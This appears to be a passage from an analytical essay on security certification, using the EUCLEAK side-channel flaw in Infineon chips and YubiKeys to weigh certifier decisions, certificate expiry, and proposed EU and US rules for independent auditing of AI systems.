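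To divide by k, Infineon's software used Euclid's method, which divides one number by another, then divides the second number by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 40 and 7, the quotients are 5, 1, 2 and 2, which are enough to reconstruct the fraction 7/40. The time each division took depended on the numbers, and a probe held near the chip could measure that time from the chip's radio emissions.

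Infineon had protected k by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number before the division, so the timing revealed only the product. But a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can try them all. Using a random number as large as k would have prevented this, as would a division method that always takes the same time. Evaluators may have missed the flaw partly because anyone checking whether k was disguised would have found that it was.

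Roche studied the software on another company's card, the Feitian A22, which had a similar chip and let him run his own programs. His first, generic attack failed, and he succeeded only after fully reverse-engineering the relevant software. He then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a token that people use to log in to websites. An attacker has to open the device and record its emissions for a few minutes. Calculating the key then takes between an hour and a day.

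NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since an attacker needs the token itself, expensive equipment and considerable skill, while using a stolen password requires none of these. The certificates also had some value. Earlier evaluations may well have led Infineon to fix easier flaws, though nobody has counted them.

### Why eighty evaluations were worth so few

If each evaluation independently had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.4⁸⁰, or about one in 7 × 10³¹. Even with a 10% chance each, it was about one in 4,600. The chance of 80 independent misses reaches 50% only if each evaluation has less than a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Either every evaluation was very poor at finding this kind of flaw, or the evaluators all tended to miss the same things. Either way, the eightieth certificate added very little evidence to the first.

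One likely source of the overlap is the repeated evaluation of similar chips. Roche counted 77 certification reports from the evaluations, covering only 18 chips in four families, and the chips used versions of the same software. A laboratory that examines a slightly changed chip has good reason to concentrate on the changes. This saves months of work, but a mistake in the first evaluation then passes into the later ones.

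Researchers had disclosed an earlier flaw in Infineon's software, called ROCA, in 2017. The software generated keys for the RSA cipher in a way that made some private keys recoverable from the matching public ones. Janovsky and colleagues describe how hard it was to find out which products were affected. In June 2017 an incident report to EU governments named two products whose certificates referred to the vulnerable chips. More than a hundred other certificates referred to the same chips, but the one for Estonia's identity cards did not, because the cards used a different chip with the same software. Estonia's government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards.

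The same study matched Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 362 products, and 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). It had a stronger correlation with their average severity (−0.28), which was lower at higher levels. Closer evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws, but different kinds of products are certified at different levels, so the correlation doesn't show whether evaluation is the cause.

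Janovsky and colleagues could match only 13% of certificates to any product in the database, so the lack of a known flaw in the rest is weak evidence of security. They left smart cards out of the comparison because that industry rarely reports its flaws there.

### Four possible decisions

The certifier should decide what chance of a flaw is acceptable before seeing the results. Suppose the hospitals and the certifier have agreed on a maximum of 10%. The certifier can't yet sign at 19%.

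The certifier is right to refuse the certificate if the red team got in and the developer won't repair the flaw, or if the developer withholds documents the evaluators need. But after a refusal, the 400 hospitals that use the gateway may keep using it or switch to a product nobody has tested, so the certifier should publish its reasons.

Narrowing the claim is quicker because it needs no new testing. If the claim covers only attacks scoring up to 9 points, the red team might find 85% of the flaws that such attacks use. With the other figures unchanged, the odds of a flaw are then 0.82 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.086 to 1, a probability of about 8%. But an attacker with the strongest restricted AI model scored 10 points in the earlier example, so the narrower claim would exclude that attacker by only one point. When a comparable model becomes freely available, the score drops to 3 and the claim covers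 that attacker, even though the 85% estimate did not account for attackers with such a model.

The certifier could instead ask for more evidence. Waiting another year at the old rate of attacks and detection would lower the chance of a flaw only from 19% to 18%. If the certifier hired a second team that works differently from the first and it found nothing, the chance would fall to 8% in a couple of months. This is the best choice for the gateway, and the second team should use the strongest available AI model if the first did not.

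If the second team finds nothing, the certifier can sign with conditions, because an 8% chance of a flaw remains. If there is a flaw and attackers make eight serious attempts in the coming year, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, they would have about a 55% chance of exploiting it, so the overall chance of a breach is about 5%. The certificate should therefore expire after twelve months and require hospitals to improve their monitoring. If the chance of detecting a breach rises from 20% to 50%, a year with no detected breach would lower the chance of a flaw from 8% to 6%, which would help the developer at renewal.

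The certificate should also list events that trigger a reassessment before it expires:

- A hospital using the certified settings suffers an intrusion and can't explain the entry point within 30 days.
- Someone publishes a tool that brings a known attack down to 13 points or fewer.
- A freely available AI model matches the one that the red teams used.
- The developer changes the login software or the cipher, as it may have to before Chrome's deadline of 15 March 2027.
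- Researchers find an exploitable flaw in another product that contains the same third-party software.

Each trigger needs a deadline and a named person who can suspend the certificate, and that person should work for the certifying body. Otherwise the developer would have to act against its own interests at the worst time, which is also the weakness of the emergency drill in the AI example.

### Expiry and withdrawal

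Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, the certifying body sets how long each certificate lasts. The European Commission's 2024 regulation normally limits this to five years, and the national certification authority must approve any longer period. The certificate holder must monitor the product for vulnerabilities and analyse their effect. The certifying body can review a certificate at the holder's request or for another good reason, and then confirm it, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope. It can also suspend a certificate for a limited time while the holder corrects a problem.

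These rules let a certifier act on new evidence, but few certificates seem to end early because of publicly known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year and could match only two of them to such a vulnerability. They suspect that companies ended most of the others for unrelated reasons.

Withdrawing a certificate also does nothing to the chips already in use. After EUCLEAK, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, certified three computer security chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The BSI told the magazine that owners could update some affected products, while others might require risk management, which in practice can mean continuing to use them with extra precautions. It also said that certified chips pass through long supply chains, so the manufacturers using them have to inform their own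 customers. By March 2025 Roche knew of corrected software for three of the four chip families, but not for the oldest, which accounted for 41 of the 77 certification reports.

A five-year certificate can outlast the risk analysis behind it. In its post of 1 December 2026, the NCSC wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, it warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so organisations may need to reconsider risks they had accepted as manageable. A certificate signed in 2024 could remain valid until 2029 even though the analysis it is based on is probably out of date.

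The NCSC also wants organisations to repair internet-facing systems within hours, long before a laboratory could evaluate the repaired version. The certifier can reduce this conflict between fast repair and evaluation by approving the developer's repair process in advance, including automatic tests that every repair must pass, and by checking the repaired versions afterwards.

### Who may assess an AI system

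Regulators make similar decisions about AI systems, but have much less experience evaluating them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers themselves assess most systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. An outside assessor, or "notified body", is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. This body must be independent of the developer and its competitors, and may not design, market or use high-risk systems itself. The developer can usually choose the body. Certificates last up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a certifier should check which date applies to a given system.

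Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them, including by attacking them, but the act doesn't require an outside assessor. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable.

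In the United States, the main proposals would create private auditors. A June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines an audit as a review by a licensed "independent verification organisation" (IVO). The auditor would check whether a developer had complied with the law and had adequate plans for limiting catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the requirement would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the audits would take place twice a year and that the auditors would have some protection from lawsuits. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would approve the auditors, but IAPP describes them as licensed by states. The auditors would also be checked for ties to the companies they monitor, according to Nextgov's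 *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

One of the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte, followed it in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI. Under an earlier, stricter bill, the Energy Department would run the tests, and a developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, describes a Senate proposal for independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents, but notes that AI bills had made little progress in Congress. In August the only enacted law on Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which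 concerns intimate images.

The Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported in June that lawmakers were amending two bills to set standards for outside assessors. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study, due by 1 November, of whether the state should license independent verification organizations and what that would cost.

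### Independence, cost and delay

The main dispute is over who picks the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developer or by a company the developer selected. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor who doesn't depend on the developer for the next contract has less reason to be lenient. The proposal would also make it harder for a developer to report only its most favourable results.

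EUCLEAK suggests that independent auditing has limits. Common Criteria already uses accredited laboratories and public certifying bodies, yet evaluators missed the same flaw for 14 years. A financially independent auditor can have all the same blind spots as the last one, and strict accreditation may make this more likely by teaching all auditors the same methods. A clearinghouse could reduce the problem by assigning auditors who use different methods and reserving part of each budget for work that no checklist requires.

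The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but points out that assessors still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they intend. If the tests are poor, a law that requires them may produce expensive paperwork and misplaced confidence.

Cost and delay are both arguments against frequent assessment. A large AI company can easily pay for a Common Criteria evaluation, but a small one may not be able to, so a revenue threshold like the one in the June draft makes sense. Delay is the harder problem. The three OpenAI models in the Zero Energy test all came out between July and November 2026, and only the first failed. If an auditor had visited in July and again in January, the two stronger models would have come out between visits. Each new model should therefore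 get at least a short test before release, with the slower audit reserved for the company's procedures.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it can support | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet record | Familiar attackers have not found an easy way in | Few people tried, or nobody noticed a success |
| Red team's null result | A stated team, with stated tools and time, could not get in | A stronger or different attacker succeeds |
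| Planted flaws | An estimate of how much a test would miss | Planted flaws are easier to find than real ones |
| Unclaimed bounty | Searchers who knew of the offer did not find a flaw worth reporting for that price | Few people searched, or a criminal paid more |
| Long expert scrutiny | A published design resists known methods | A new idea or a better searcher appears |
| Fuzzing | Inputs like those tested rarely cause a detectable failure | The fuzzer never reaches the code, or the failure looks normal |
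| Statistical leakage test | The measured signals show no dependence on the data, up to a stated number of measurements | The attacker takes more measurements or uses another signal |
| Memory-safe language | One class of flaw is rare | The attacker uses a different class |
| Audit of paper ballots | The reported winner really won | Nobody protected the paper, or voters did not check it |
| Formal proof | The model meets its specification for every input | The specification or the model leaves something out |
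| Earlier certificates | Evaluators found no attack within the limit at the time | Later evaluations repeat the same blind spot, or the product and its attackers change |
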